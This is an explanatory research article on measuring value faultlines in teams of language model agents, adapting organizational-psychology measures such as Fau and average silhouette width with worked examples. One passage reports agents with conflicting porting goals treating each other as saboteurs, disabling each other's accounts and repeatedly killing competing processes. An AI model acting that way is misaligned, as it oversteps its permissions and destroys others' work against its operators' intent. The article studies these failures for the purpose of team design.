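# Measuring value faultlines in teams of language model agents

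## What is a faultline, and why might a team of language model agents have one?

A faultline is a hypothetical line that could split a group into subgroups because several of its members' attributes align. The organizational researchers Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan introduced the idea in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* (1998) to explain why some mixed work groups split while other, equally mixed groups stay together. They took the term from geology, where a fault can stay inactive for a long time until an outside force moves it. Research since then has mostly studied people, and much of it uses demographic attributes such as age, sex and profession.

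Teams of language model agents may also have faultlines. A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can take actions, send messages and pursue a task. An agent team is a group of these agents that exchange messages as they work towards a shared goal, such as building a program. Developers can fill a team with copies of one model, but they increasingly mix models from several providers, as Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Suppose the agents in a team differ in how they weigh caution against speed, honesty against tact, and privacy against convenience. If the same agents side together each time, the team has a value faultline, which is a faultline whose attributes are values rather than demographics or roles. Lau and Murnighan wrote mainly about demographics, but they also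 named personal values as a possible basis for faultlines.

### Diversity and faultlines

A group can be diverse without having a faultline. Lau and Murnighan showed this with two three-person groups that have the same mix of attributes, though only one group divides clearly into two against one. The table below gives an example with made-up attributes.

| | Group with a clear division | Group without one |
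|---|---|---|
| First member | woman, engineer, under 40 | woman, engineer, over 40 |
| Second member | woman, engineer, under 40 | woman, accountant, under 40 |
| Third member | man, accountant, over 40 | man, engineer, under 40 |

Each group has two women and a man, two engineers and an accountant, and two people under 40 and one over. In the left-hand group, every attribute separates the man from the two women. In the right-hand group, each pair shares exactly one attribute, so a member who finds an ally on one question will find a different ally on the next. Attributes that divide a group in different ways are called cross-cutting.

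The usual measure of diversity for categories is Blau's index, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of members in each category. It is the probability that two members drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. In both groups here, the index for sex is 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)², or about 0.44, and it is also 0.44 for profession and for age. Because the index covers one attribute at a time, it doesn't measure whether members who differ on one attribute also differ on the others.

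Values are usually recorded as scores, and researchers measure differences in scores with tools other than Blau's index. Taniguchi (谷口, 2023), following an older scheme by Harrison and Klein, keeps Blau's index for differences of kind and lists the standard deviation and the average Euclidean (straight-line) distance for differences in values, beliefs and attitudes. The standard deviation of a single value has the same limitation as Blau's index. Average distance can even be lower in a group with a clear division than in one without. *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the value diversity of an agent system as the straight-line distance between two agents' survey answers, divided by the largest distance the survey allows and averaged over all pairs. We can apply this formula to the table by coding the attributes as 0 and 1. In the left-hand group, which has the clear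 division, one pair is identical and two pairs are as far apart as possible, so the average is 0.67. In the right-hand group, every pair differs on two of the three attributes, so the average is √(2/3), or 0.82. This isn't a defect for Xu and colleagues' purpose, which is to detect agents becoming too alike, but a designer who read a high score as a warning of a split would pick the wrong group.

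Lau and Murnighan expected faultlines to be strongest at moderate diversity. If all members are alike, they have no differences to split along, and if every member differs from every other on every attribute, no two have enough in common to form a subgroup. Faultline strength measures how cleanly a group's attributes divide it into subgroups whose members are similar to each other and different from those in other subgroups.

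### Dormant and activated faultlines

A team may have a faultline that never affects it. Jehn and Bezrukova (2010), in *The faultline activation process and the effects of activated faultlines*, call a faultline dormant when it is only a potential division based on who is in the group, and activated when members perceive subgroups along it. They argued that dormant faultlines do not become active divisions by themselves, and that something else about the group has to trigger them. In human teams, the harm seems to depend on activation, according to Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature*.

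A group's task can activate a faultline. Any group has many attributes and therefore many possible faultlines, and Lau and Murnighan held that the task decides which of them matters. A committee that drafts a parental-leave policy has a reason to notice who has children. If the same committee has to choose an accounting system, the accountants stand out instead. Similarly, a team of agents that differ sharply over caution could convert ten thousand dates from one format to another without conflict, but they would have something to disagree about if they had to decide whether to release a product with a known minor defect.

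A score that uses only the team's composition therefore measures the dormant faultline. Showing that the faultline is active requires separate evidence. With people, researchers can ask members whether they see subgroups. Agents will answer that question too, but it is hard to know how reliable their answers are, so their behavior is better evidence.

### Where differences in values come from

A team made up of copies of one model with the same prompt has few differences along which a faultline could form. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model set out to build a game, and 18 of them independently created a code branch with exactly the same name. Anthropic attributes differences between agents to the underlying model, the context and the scaffolding, which is the software around the model. A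 designer mostly controls differences in values by choosing the model families, the personas and the roles or instructions.

A model family is the line of models an agent comes from, such as Qwen or Gemma. The evidence that families differ in values is good but not uniform. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. The pattern was less clear for other values, such as business effectiveness. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used choices in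 50 clinical dilemmas to infer a profile of how each model weighed autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. Their twelve models were about as varied as a panel of 25 physicians. The average divergence between two profiles was 0.100 for the models and 0.114 for the physicians, a difference that was not significant.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found nearly the opposite. They gave ten American and Chinese models everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions that reflected different values. The value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more. However, those profiles are totals of how often a model chose each of ten values across thousands of questions, so two models could disagree on many single questions and still have the same totals. The average human profile also correlated with the average model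 profile at 0.99, so the totals may partly reflect which values tend to produce sensible advice on Reddit. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, searched for disagreement. The most likely reading is that model families agree on most ordinary advice but disagree on particular hard trade-offs, so the difference would matter to a team only if its task involved one of those trade-offs.

A persona is a description in the prompt that tells an agent who it is and what it cares about. It is the most direct way to put different values into a team that runs on a single model. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (2025) describes groups of 4, 10 and 30 agents with personas drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which includes security, benevolence and self-direction. Xu and colleagues instead told five agents that they came from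 Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand and had them answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey. With all five agents on one model, the highest diversity score among 18 systems was 36 out of 100, compared with 44 for the majority answers of the real populations. Some of that 36 is noise, since random variation in the models' answers produced scores between 7 and 15. Mixing models raised the best score by less than two points, so in this survey the personas seem to account for most of the diversity that was not noise.

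A model given a persona does not always act on that persona's values. Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that matched a named value, and they picked correctly about 89% of the time. When the models were told to act as a person who holds that value, accuracy fell, by as much as 6.6% for one model on one value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) examines whether a prompt can give a model a coherent set of values, with human-like links between those values and its behavior.

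Agents with the same model and persona can still come into conflict when their roles or instructions differ. Anthropic told three copies of one model to port a program to another language, but gave each copy a different target language and did not mention the other copies. The copies soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes. This is a conflict of goals more than of values, and because each agent had a different goal, there were no subgroups for a faultline to separate. A milder version is common in ordinary teams, where one agent's instructions reward finding problems and another's reward finishing on time. Such instructions can influence an agent's choices much as a persona does.

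How differences are distributed across a team matters as much as what the differences are. In a team of four, for example, two Qwen agents might have cautious personas and review code, while two Gemma agents have bold personas and write it. Family, persona and role then all divide the team into the same two pairs. If a Gemma agent took over one of the reviewing jobs and a Qwen agent got one of the bold personas, these divisions would begin to cut across each other. The attributes in a value faultline, however, are the scores in each agent's value profile, which covers a fixed list of values, and not its family, persona or role. Those scores may or may not follow what the designer intended.

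### What counts as a value split

A value split is the observable behavior of an activated value faultline, in which agents vote, send messages or agree along a line that matches their value profiles. In a team of six, for example, the three agents that score highest on security might repeatedly vote to delay a release and write mostly to one another, while the other three vote to ship. These votes and messages leave a record that researchers can analyze. Del Giudice and colleagues used only each agent's vote and choice of recipients in each round, and compared the groupings they found with what shuffled labels would produce by chance.

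Disagreement alone is not enough to show a faultline. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can answer the same question differently twice, and a four-to-two vote may be due to chance. If the team runs again, a split caused by values should put the same agents on the same sides, while a random split should divide them differently. This test is realistic because models can be very consistent in their choices. When Chandak and colleagues put every dilemma to each model ten times, eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases.

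The three-person example has a lone dissenter because a team of three can only split two against one. In a larger team, a lone dissenter is harder to interpret. The agent could be acting on its values, or it could have misread the task or have a quirk that no other agent shares. Zhang and colleagues treated a model as an outlier if it differed from at least nine of the other eleven, and such cases sometimes revealed clear misbehavior. Requiring at least two agents on each side is safer, and it means that a team needs at least four agents to show a value split.

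Agents may also disagree because they know different things. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, and the group's combined facts favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. This kind of split should close once everyone has the same information. If the agents have read every fact and still split the same way, values become a much better explanation.

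### Why a designer would want a warning

Anthropic's catalogue covers failures of coordination, conformity, knowledge and incompatible goals. It does not test for value splits, but several of its cases suggest what harm one might do. Teams of 80 agents on two older models proposed hundreds of changes to a shared program but merged only a small fraction, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. In the fight over programming languages, the same two models usually won by force or failed to reach a settlement within four hours, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The conformity cases show that when agents are all alike, they all make the same mistake at once. The natural remedy is to mix models and personas, but this can also create a value faultline by accident. The designer chooses the mix before the agents exchange any messages, so a score that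 worked from the mix alone would let the designer spot a faultline while the team is still easy to change.

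## How is faultline strength calculated?

Every faultline score starts from a table with one row for each team member and one column for each attribute. For a value faultline, the rows are the agents' value profiles. Bahargam, Golshan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Team-Formation Algorithm for Faultline Minimization* that Lau and Murnighan offered principles for measuring faultlines but no formula. Other researchers have since proposed at least ten formulas. The two most useful for agent teams, Fau and the average silhouette width (ASW), both divide the team into subgroups in many different ways, score each division, and keep the best score.

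### Two teams with the same diversity

We can calculate faultline strength by hand for a team of four agents. Suppose we describe each agent with three digits, for caution, honesty and privacy in that order, where 1 means the agent gives that value high priority and 0 means it doesn't.

| Agent | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| B | 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| D | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |

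In both teams, every value splits the agents two against two, so Blau's index is 0.5 for each value. But in Team 1 the same pairs side together every time, while in Team 2 agent A sides with B on caution, with C on honesty and with D on privacy. Shaw (2004) argued in *The development and analysis of a measure of group faultlines* that indices of dispersion cannot capture this pattern.

### Fau

Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003), in *Cracks in Diversity Research*, introduced Fau, which is the largest share of a team's total variation that any division into two subgroups explains. The calculation has four steps:

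1. List every way to divide the team into two subgroups. A team of n members has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 of them. Each member can go to either side, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements, but swapping the two sides changes nothing, and one of the remaining arrangements leaves a side empty.
2. For each division, calculate the variation between the subgroups, which is how far the subgroup averages lie from the team average.
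3. Divide it by the total variation, which is how far the individual members lie from the team average.
4. Take the largest of these ratios.

For a single division, the ratio is

Σⱼ Σₖ nₖ (x̄ⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)² ÷ Σⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼₖ − x̄ⱼ)²

where xᵢⱼₖ is the score of member i of subgroup k on value j, x̄ⱼₖ is the subgroup's average on that value, x̄ⱼ is the team's average, and nₖ is the number of members in the subgroup.

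A team of four agents can be divided into two subgroups in seven ways. Four of these isolate one agent, and three split the team into pairs. In Team 1, the team average is 0.5 on every value, and every agent is 0.5 away from it. The total variation is therefore 4 agents × 3 values × 0.5² = 3. If we put A and B in one subgroup and C and D in the other, the subgroup averages are 1 and 0 on every value, so the variation between subgroups is 3 × (2 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.5²) = 3. The ratio is 3/3, so Fau is 1.

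The total variation in Team 2 is also 3. The same division now separates the agents only on caution, where the subgroup averages are 1 and 0 and the variation between subgroups is 1. Both subgroups average 0.5 on honesty and privacy, so those values add nothing, and the ratio is 1/3. Another division puts agent A alone in one subgroup. A scores 1 on each value and the other three agents average 1/3, so each value contributes (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3. The three contributions add up to 1, and the ratio is again 1/3. The other five divisions give the same result, so Fau is 1/3.

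Fau is therefore above zero for Team 2, even though the team's values cut across each other completely. It is above zero for every team whose members are not all identical. Isolating each member in turn gives n ratios that average 1/(n − 1), so the largest ratio cannot be lower than that. The minimum is 0.5 for a team of three, 0.33 for four and 0.11 for ten. A score of 0.5 thus means no faultline at all in a team of three but is well above the minimum in a team of ten. Comparing Fau across team sizes is misleading unless the comparison accounts for this minimum.

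Fau can also be high because of one unusual member. *Examples of faultline scores for two teams*, an appendix to a journal article, works through the calculation for a real team of four, using professional level, cultural background and how meaningful each member found the work. Three members are Caucasian, and the fourth is an Asian postdoc who found the work least meaningful. The seven possible divisions give ratios from 0.12 to 0.70, and the highest comes from isolating the postdoc. The best division into two pairs explains only 0.43 of the variation. Similarly, if three agents score 111 and one scores 000, Fau is 1, the same as for Team 1. Because a lone dissenter is weak evidence of a value split, a researcher should drop the divisions that isolate one agent before taking the maximum.

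The limit of two subgroups is part of the method. If the number of subgroups could vary, the best division would always put each member in a subgroup of one, because this leaves no variation within subgroups and makes the ratio 1, as Bahargam and colleagues point out. The limit also keeps the calculation manageable. The number of ways to divide a team into any number of subgroups, known as the Bell number, grows much faster than the number of ways to divide it in two:

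| Members | Divisions into two subgroups | Divisions into any number of subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 6 | 31 | 203 |
| 10 | 511 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 524,287 | about 52 trillion |
| 30 | about 537 million | about 8 × 10²³ |

(The last column includes the case where the whole team forms one group.) A computer can check every way to divide a team of ten, even when any number of subgroups is allowed. For a team the size of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents, it can check every division into two subgroups, but there are too many divisions to check when any number of subgroups is allowed.

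### Average silhouette width

ASW compares how close each member is to its own subgroup and to the nearest other subgroup. Each member i gets a score, called its silhouette:

s(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the member's average distance to the others in its own subgroup. To find b, we calculate the member's average distance to each of the other subgroups and take the smallest. If a member is 1 unit from its own subgroup and 3 units from the nearest other one, its silhouette is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. The silhouette is 0 if the two distances are equal and negative if the member is closer to another subgroup than to its own. A member alone in its subgroup has no a, and by convention its silhouette is 0. The ASW of a division is the average of the members' silhouettes, and the team's faultline strength is the highest ASW of any division.

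In Team 1, with A and B in one subgroup and C and D in the other, each agent is identical to its partner, so a is 0. Each agent differs from both agents in the other subgroup on all three values, so b is √3, or about 1.73. Every silhouette is therefore 1, and so is the ASW. In Team 2, any two agents differ on exactly two values, so every distance is √2. However we divide the team, a equals b for each agent that has a partner, and agents without a partner score 0 by convention, so the ASW is 0. The ASW is also lower than Fau for the team with a lone dissenter, because the three agents that agree have silhouettes of 1 and the dissenter has 0, for an average of 0.75.

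ASW can compare divisions with different numbers of subgroups because, unlike Fau, it doesn't automatically improve as the number of subgroups grows. Splitting a natural subgroup lowers b. If we cut a tight group of four in half, each member is then very close to the other half, which is now the nearest other subgroup.

Because there are so many possible divisions, Bertolt Meyer and Andreas Glenz, who developed ASW as a faultline measure, used a search that does not check them all. Bahargam and colleagues describe it in three steps. The search starts with each member in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. It does this twice, with a different rule for similarity each time, which produces two candidate divisions for every possible number of subgroups. It then calculates the ASW of each candidate. Finally, it tries to improve each candidate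 by moving members between subgroups one at a time, keeping whichever move raises the ASW most and stopping when no move helps. The highest ASW found is the team's score. This procedure can miss the true maximum, since a better division may be reachable only by moving two members at once. For teams of up to about ten agents, checking every division is safer.

### A team with three subgroups

The difference between Fau and ASW matters most when a team has more than two natural subgroups. Meyer (2023) gives an example in the documentation for asw.cluster, a software package that calculates ASW, Fau and most of the other measures. The example has two invented teams of six people who differ in age, gender and ethnicity. One team has no obvious subgroups. The other consists of three pairs: two women aged 22 and 23 of ethnicity A, two men aged 39 and 42 of ethnicity B, and two men aged 51 and 57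 of ethnicity C.

ASW correctly identifies the three pairs and gives the team a score of 0.81, against 0.33 for the mixed team. Fau can form only two subgroups, so it separates the two women from the four men. This split is wrong, or at best incomplete, even though the score of 0.77 looks reasonable. A team of agents with two copies each of three models could have the same structure. If those agents later split into three pairs, a researcher who relied on Fau would have predicted a strong faultline in the wrong place.

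The mixed team's ASW is well above 0, even though the team has no obvious subgroups, because some of its members happen to be more alike than others. ASW was 0 in the four-agent example only because all the distances were equal, which is rare with real attributes.

### What the other measures add

Fau and ASW are both ratios, so a team whose two pairs differ slightly can score as high as one whose pairs are far apart. Bezrukova, Jehn and colleagues (2005), in *Do faultlines hurt or help?*, proposed a second quantity, faultline distance, to measure how far apart the subgroups are. For example, Fau is 1 for a team of two white men aged 21 and two Black women aged 25, and it is still 1 if the women are 50. But if ten years of age count as much as a difference in sex or race, the distance between the subgroup averages is about 1.5 in the first team and 3.2 in the second.

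Later work by the same group multiplied Fau by this distance. Meyer advises against this, arguing that Fau already accounts for the distances between members and the extra factor adds no information. That seems too strong, since Fau is identical for the two teams just described. But the product can give a weak faultline with a large distance the same score as a strong faultline with a small one, so it is clearer to report strength and distance separately. The distance is essential for agents, because two pairs with profiles as alike as those in Huang and colleagues' study could still have a Fau of 1 if their tiny differences lined up.

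Several other measures produce a score without identifying who belongs to which subgroup. For each attribute, Shaw's index measures how similar team members are on the other attributes, both within and across that attribute's categories. Trezzini's index measures how polarized a team's combinations of categories are. Both require categories, so a researcher has to divide numerical scores into bands, and two agents that score 49 and 51 can end up in different bands. The results can be sensitive to how the bands are defined. Meyer's example, apparently by mistake, puts a 44-year-old in a band labeled "40 to 50" and a 40-year-old on the same team in one labeled "40 to 49", so two similar women count as different.

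A third measure of this kind, Gibson and Vermeulen's subgroup strength, counts how many attributes each pair of members shares and takes the standard deviation of those counts. In Team 1 of the four-agent example, two pairs share all three values and the other four pairs share none, so the standard deviation is 1.41. In Team 2, every pair shares one value, so the standard deviation is 0. The measure works well here and is quick to calculate, but a team with three agents that score 111 and one that scores 000 gets 1.5, which is higher than the score for an even split. A score without subgroup membership is also harder to test, because it predicts that a team will split but not which agents will group together.

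Two further measures run into trouble when a team has few members. van Knippenberg, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity faultlines, shared objectives, and top management team performance*, use regression to predict each attribute from all the others. For three attributes x, y and z, the faultline score is

R(x from y, z) × R(y from x, z) × R(z from x, y)

where R is the multiple correlation, which runs from 0 when the other attributes explain nothing to 1 when they explain everything. The score is 1 for Team 1 and 0 for Team 2, as it should be. But if a single attribute is unrelated to the rest, the whole product is 0. Suppose four agents split the same way on nine values and the tenth value cuts across that split. Fau is then 0.9 and ASW is 0.68, while the product of correlations is 0.

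van Knippenberg and colleagues intended this. In their view, a faultline on three attributes exists only if all three are involved, and they calculate separate scores for each pair of attributes to catch the rest. That is helpful with three attributes, because it reveals which combination matters, but a profile of ten values has 45 pairs. The regressions also need more members than a typical agent team has. With ten numerical values and four agents, nine predictors have to fit only four data points, so the fit is almost always perfect and nearly every team scores 1.

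Lawrence and Zyphur (2011), in *Identifying Organizational Faultlines with Latent Class Cluster Analysis*, proposed a method for larger groups, arguing that Fau, faultline distance and Shaw's index had been limited to small groups and to two or three attributes. The method fits a series of statistical models, each assuming a different number of hidden classes, and keeps the model that best balances fit against complexity. Faultline strength then depends on how certain each member's class assignment is. This could suit a population of several hundred agents, but a team of six often provides too little data for the models to produce a result.

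The table shows the results of the measures in asw.cluster for the two invented teams of six. The measures use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The two indices that require categories use age bands.

| Measure | Mixed team | Team of three pairs | Subgroups it identifies in the team of three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASW | 0.33 | 0.81 | the three pairs |
| Fau | 0.55 | 0.77 | two women, four men |
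| Fau × distance | 9.20 | 19.20 | two women, four men |
| Shaw's index | 0.05 | 0.60 | none |
| Trezzini's index | 0.22 | 0.34 | none |
| Subgroup strength | 0.71 | 1.00 | none |
| Product of correlations | 0.993 | 0.989 | none |
| Latent classes | no result | no result | none |

Six of the eight measures rank the team of three pairs higher, by margins that range from narrow to wide. The product of correlations is close to 1 for both teams because the regressions are fitted to so few people.

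### Conflict triangles

Bahargam and colleagues wanted a score fast enough to sort hundreds of people into teams with weak faultlines, and ASW was far too slow for that. Their measure counts conflict triangles, which are sets of three members where two share a category and the third doesn't. For one attribute, the number of conflict triangles is

Σ (r choose 2) × (n − r)

where n is the size of the team, r is the number of members in a category, and the sum runs over all the categories. The formula picks two members from the same category and one from outside it. The result is 0 if all members are alike and also 0 if they are all different, in line with Lau and Murnighan's theory.

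The measure weights each triangle by the share of attributes on which it appears. This is meant to account for alignment, but it doesn't. Team 1 has four conflict triangles, and each appears on all three values, so its score is 4 × 1 = 4. Team 2 has twelve, and each appears on one of the three values, so its score is 12 × 1/3 = 4. The teams tie because adding up the weighted triangles is the same as counting the triangles for each attribute separately and averaging the counts. This shortcut makes the measure fast to compute, but it also gives it the same weakness as Blau's index.

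Making the weight rise faster than the number of aligned attributes fixes this problem. If a triangle that appears on three values counts nine times as much as one that appears on a single value, Team 1 scores 36 and Team 2 scores 12. Bahargam and colleagues describe a general version of this measure and estimate its weights from the grades of student project teams. Triangles aligned on six attributes had a weight of 0.233, more than four times the 0.053 for triangles aligned on three, though the estimates did not rise steadily with the number of attributes. The fast shortcut doesn't work for the general version, but a team of a handful of agents doesn't need it.

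### How the measures compare

Meyer and Glenz (2013), in *Team faultline measures*, compared the available measures in computer simulations. According to a later summary by Bahargam and colleagues, ASW did better than the alternatives, and subgroup strength was competitive. Meyer later reported that multiplying Fau by distance added nothing to Fau and that correlations between attributes could change the scores considerably. The latent class method tended to find strong faultlines whether or not the subgroups were very homogeneous, and with small, very homogeneous subgroups it often failed to produce a result.

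These results are a good reason to use ASW when a team may have more than two subgroups. But Meyer and Glenz were testing their own measure, and a simulation can only show whether a score recovers the structure built into the data, not whether real members act on it.

A comparison on real teams was less favorable to ASW. Bahargam and colleagues scored 85 student teams of about six members each and compared the scores with project grades and member satisfaction. The correlations with grades were −0.21 for conflict triangles, −0.23 for subgroup strength and −0.04 for ASW. The correlations with satisfaction were −0.26, −0.34 and 0.02, respectively. The strongest correlation explains only about 12% of the variation in satisfaction between teams. The result for conflict triangles is also weak evidence about faultlines, because the version they used depends on each attribute separately. The students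 may have worked less well with certain mixes of nationality or degree program, whether or not those attributes lined up.

The same paper found that the three measures agreed fairly well on artificial teams, with correlations above 0.65. But these teams consisted of perfectly homogeneous subgroups, so their attributes were nearly always aligned. Few of them were like Team 2, where the measures disagree most.

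### Scales and weights

The attributes need a common scale before any of these distances can be calculated. If one value runs from 0 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, the first will dominate the score. Researchers commonly divide each numerical attribute by its standard deviation. They turn each category into a 0-or-1 variable and multiply it by 0.707, or 1/√2. Two members in different categories then differ by 0.707 on two variables, so the distance between them is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

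The choice of standard deviation matters because dividing by a single team's standard deviation would make even trivial differences look large. *Examples of faultline scores for two teams* uses the standard deviation across all the teams in its sample. For agents, the natural reference is a large pool of models and personas, so that a difference counts as large only if it is large relative to the variation in that pool.

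Rescaling can also change which subgroup a member is assigned to. When Meyer switched the mixed team of six from hand-picked weights to standard deviations, its ASW rose only from 0.33 to 0.34, but the best division changed from three against three to four against two. The woman who moved had a negative silhouette in the first division, so she already fit poorly in her subgroup. Individual silhouettes are therefore worth checking before predicting which side an agent will take.

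Even when attributes are on a common scale, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each one. In studies of people, they often treat ten years of age as equal to a difference in gender or ethnicity, a choice that Meyer calls apparently arbitrary. The weights can greatly affect the result. Suppose four agents differ on two values that cut across each other, so that A and B are more cautious than C and D, while A and C are more honest than B and D. With equal weights, Fau is 0.5 and ASW is 0.17. Tripling the weight of caution raises Fau to 0.9 and ASW to 0.68.

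A questionnaire can give some values more weight than others without anyone choosing the weights. Because squared distances add up, nine questions about caution count as much as one question with triple weight. A value list with many items on safety and few on honesty will therefore tend to find faultlines over safety.

Bahmani, Semnani-Azad and colleagues (2018) tested how weights affect predictions about real people in *Team Faultline Measures*. They put 97 students into four-person negotiation teams and, after a planning session of about two hours, asked them whether their team had split into subgroups. They then calculated Fau, Fau times distance, and ASW, each with eleven sets of weights for gender, age and ethnicity. Seven of the 33 scores were significantly related to the students' reports, five negatively and two positively. With the usual weights, none of the three measures was significantly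 related to the reports. With ASW, giving age full weight and the other attributes 0.4 produced a strong positive coefficient (1.98), while lowering the 0.4 to 0.1 produced a strong negative one (−2.28).

These reversals probably exaggerate the problem. A standardized coefficient can't exceed 1 in a regression with one predictor, so several versions of the score must have been in the same regression. When predictors are nearly identical, their coefficients often take large values with opposite signs. The sample was also small, with only about 24 teams, and the students were nearly all the same age. Still, the study shows that a researcher who tries many weights can easily find one that seems to work. For agents, researchers should base the weights on the task, giving more weight to the values it brings into conflict, and fix them before seeing how the team behaves.

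### Correlated values

A related problem is that a single underlying difference can count twice when attributes tend to go together. Older employees have usually been with a company longer, so age and tenure partly measure the same thing. Values can overlap in the same way, for example if agents that score high on security nearly always score high on conformity too.

Meyer and Glenz proposed to correct for this by replacing the ordinary straight-line distance with the Mahalanobis distance. For two members with profiles x and y, it is

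√((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y))

where S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together. A difference that follows the usual pattern, such as being both older and longer in the job, counts for less than it would otherwise. A difference that goes against the pattern counts for more.

The correction can reverse a ranking. In another example from Meyer, two teams of six differ only in age and tenure, which correlate at 0.82. With ordinary distances, ASW is 0.47 for the first team and 0.78 for the second, which again consists of three pairs. With Mahalanobis distances, the first team stays at 0.47, but the second drops to 0.34. Its oldest pair is no longer grouped together, because the 57-year-old has a tenure of 20 years and the 51-year-old has 22, the opposite of what their ages would suggest.

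Whether the correction is an improvement depends on why the attributes correlate. If two scores measure the same value under different names, the correction rightly removes the double counting. If they measure separate values that occur together, the agents disagree about two things, and the correction removes part of the alignment that a faultline score is supposed to measure. The example also shows a drawback, since a two-year difference in tenure was enough to split a pair that looks like a natural subgroup. It would be sensible to calculate both versions and to be cautious about any faultline that appears in only one.

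The correction also needs covariances calculated from many more agents than there are in one team, all with the same list of values. If there are at least as many values as agents, the covariance matrix of a single team has no inverse, and the distance can't be calculated. If there is exactly one more agent than values, as in a team of four agents with three values, the distance can usually be calculated, but every pair of agents comes out equally far apart, and ASW is 0 whatever the agents' values are.

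## Do faultlines predict conflict in human teams?

Human teams with stronger faultlines tend to have more conflict, but the link is too unreliable to predict what any one team will do. The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Thatcher and colleagues of 168 studies covering 24,953 teams. Dormant faultlines were correlated with more conflict and with activated faultlines. They had no direct link to a team's performance or its members' satisfaction, although many researchers had believed they did.

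The harm came through activation, meaning an actual division within the team. A team's composition made activation more likely, and activation was associated with more conflict, worse performance and lower satisfaction. The size of an indirect effect like this is the product of its two component effects. Suppose that a faultline score has an effect of 0.3 on activation and that activation has an effect of 0.4 on conflict (both numbers are made up). The score's effect on conflict through activation is then only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A designer who knows only the team's composition has a much weaker predictor of conflict than one who can see whether the team has already divided.

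Thatcher and colleagues also found that, once they accounted for activation, teams with stronger dormant faultlines did more information elaboration, meaning that members exchanged, discussed and combined what they knew. One plausible reason is that people find it easier to raise an awkward fact when they have an ally on the team. A benefit like this can offset a harm. If the direct effect on some outcome is +0.12 and the effect through activation is −0.12, the overall correlation is zero, even though the faultline affects the outcome in two ways.

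The link between faultlines and performance also depended on the type of team and study. Dormant faultlines were associated with worse performance in laboratory studies and in teams other than top management teams and boards.

An earlier meta-analysis, Thatcher and Patel's *Demographic Faultlines* (2011), pooled 39 studies of 4,366 teams. It reported that stronger demographic faultlines increased conflict and reduced cohesion, satisfaction and performance, with a larger drop in performance than in satisfaction. Thatcher and Patel later retracted the paper because they had discovered errors that might affect its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *Doing the right thing*. They also co-wrote the 2024 analysis, which covers almost six times as many teams and still found a link to conflict, but no general harm to performance. Older claims of such a harm therefore need checking if they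 rest on the retracted paper.

### Task conflict and relationship conflict

Researchers usually distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between the people who do it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) give disputes over procedures, the distribution of resources and the interpretation of facts as examples of task conflict. Their examples of relationship conflict are disputes over personal taste, political preferences, interpersonal style and values.

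Values don't fit neatly into this scheme. By this definition, two colleagues who argue about whether lying is ever acceptable have a relationship conflict. If they argue about whether to tell a customer about a minor defect, they have a task conflict because the dispute is about a policy, even though it may come from the same difference in values. A value faultline in a working team would probably show up mostly as task conflict, since the team has to make decisions and has little reason to debate ethics in general.

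The distinction between task and relationship conflict matters because, as De Dreu and Weingart noted, many researchers came to believe that task conflict could help a team under the right conditions. *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, a later meta-analysis, found that task conflict, relationship conflict, process conflict (over who does what) and status conflict (over who ranks where) were all associated with lower team performance on average. Some teams may still gain from a good argument, but a designer shouldn't assume that a split over the task is harmless.

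It is unclear which kind of conflict faultlines predict better. Thatcher and Patel reported increases in both kinds, but their figures can't settle the question because of the retraction. Some teams may not separate the two kinds. The organizational researcher Eric Molleman gave students 17 questions adapted from a scale that covers different kinds of conflict. Their answers were so closely related that a single conflict score summarized them best.

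### Attributes that members cannot see

A person's age and sex are usually visible but their values are not, and this seems to affect whether a faultline is activated. Thatcher and colleagues found a stronger link between dormant and activated faultlines when the faultlines were demographic. A value faultline may therefore be more likely to stay dormant than a demographic one of the same strength.

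*Diversity in Demographic Characteristics, Abilities and Personality Traits* (Molleman, 2005) compared visible and hidden attributes in the same 99 teams, each made up of four first-year business students at a Dutch university. The teams worked together in a 13-week course, on assignments such as measuring waiting times in a fast-food restaurant. About halfway through, the students answered questions about themselves, the conflicts in their team and its cohesion, which is how strongly members identify with the team and stick together.

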